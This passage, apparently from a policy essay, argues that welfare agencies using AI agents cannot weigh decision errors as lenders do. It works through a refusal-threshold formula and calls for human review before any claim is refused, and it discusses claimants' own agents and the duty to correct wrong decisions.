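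But the agency cannot weigh errors as a lender does. Let $q$ be the chance that a claim is valid, $H$ the harm of wrongly refusing it and $W$ the cost of wrongly paying it. On costs alone, the agent should refuse if

$$q < \frac{W}{W+H}$$

With $H$ at $4,500 and $W$ at $500, the agent would refuse every claim with less than a 10% chance of being valid. Among 1,000 claims with an 8% chance, it would wrongly refuse about 80. Those 80 claimants have a right to the payment and cannot apply to another welfare agency, whereas a lender may turn away people who could have repaid because nobody has a right to a loan. The agent could safely approve clear claims on its own, but a person should examine the evidence before the agency refuses anyone.

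Claimants will also use their own agents. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) complained in November that nobody senior in the UK government had published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. He argued that the rules for these agents should not simply become a subset of the rules for commerce. This is sensible because a shop that refuses to deal with an agent loses only a sale, whereas a welfare office that refuses might shut out a disabled claimant who relies on one.

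Reasonable steps are also the wrong test for the outcome of a claim. A lender that checked properly has usually complied with its duty even if the borrower later defaults, but a claimant who meets the conditions is owed the payment even if the agent worked carefully and still got the answer wrong. The agency therefore has to correct the decision as well as explain it.
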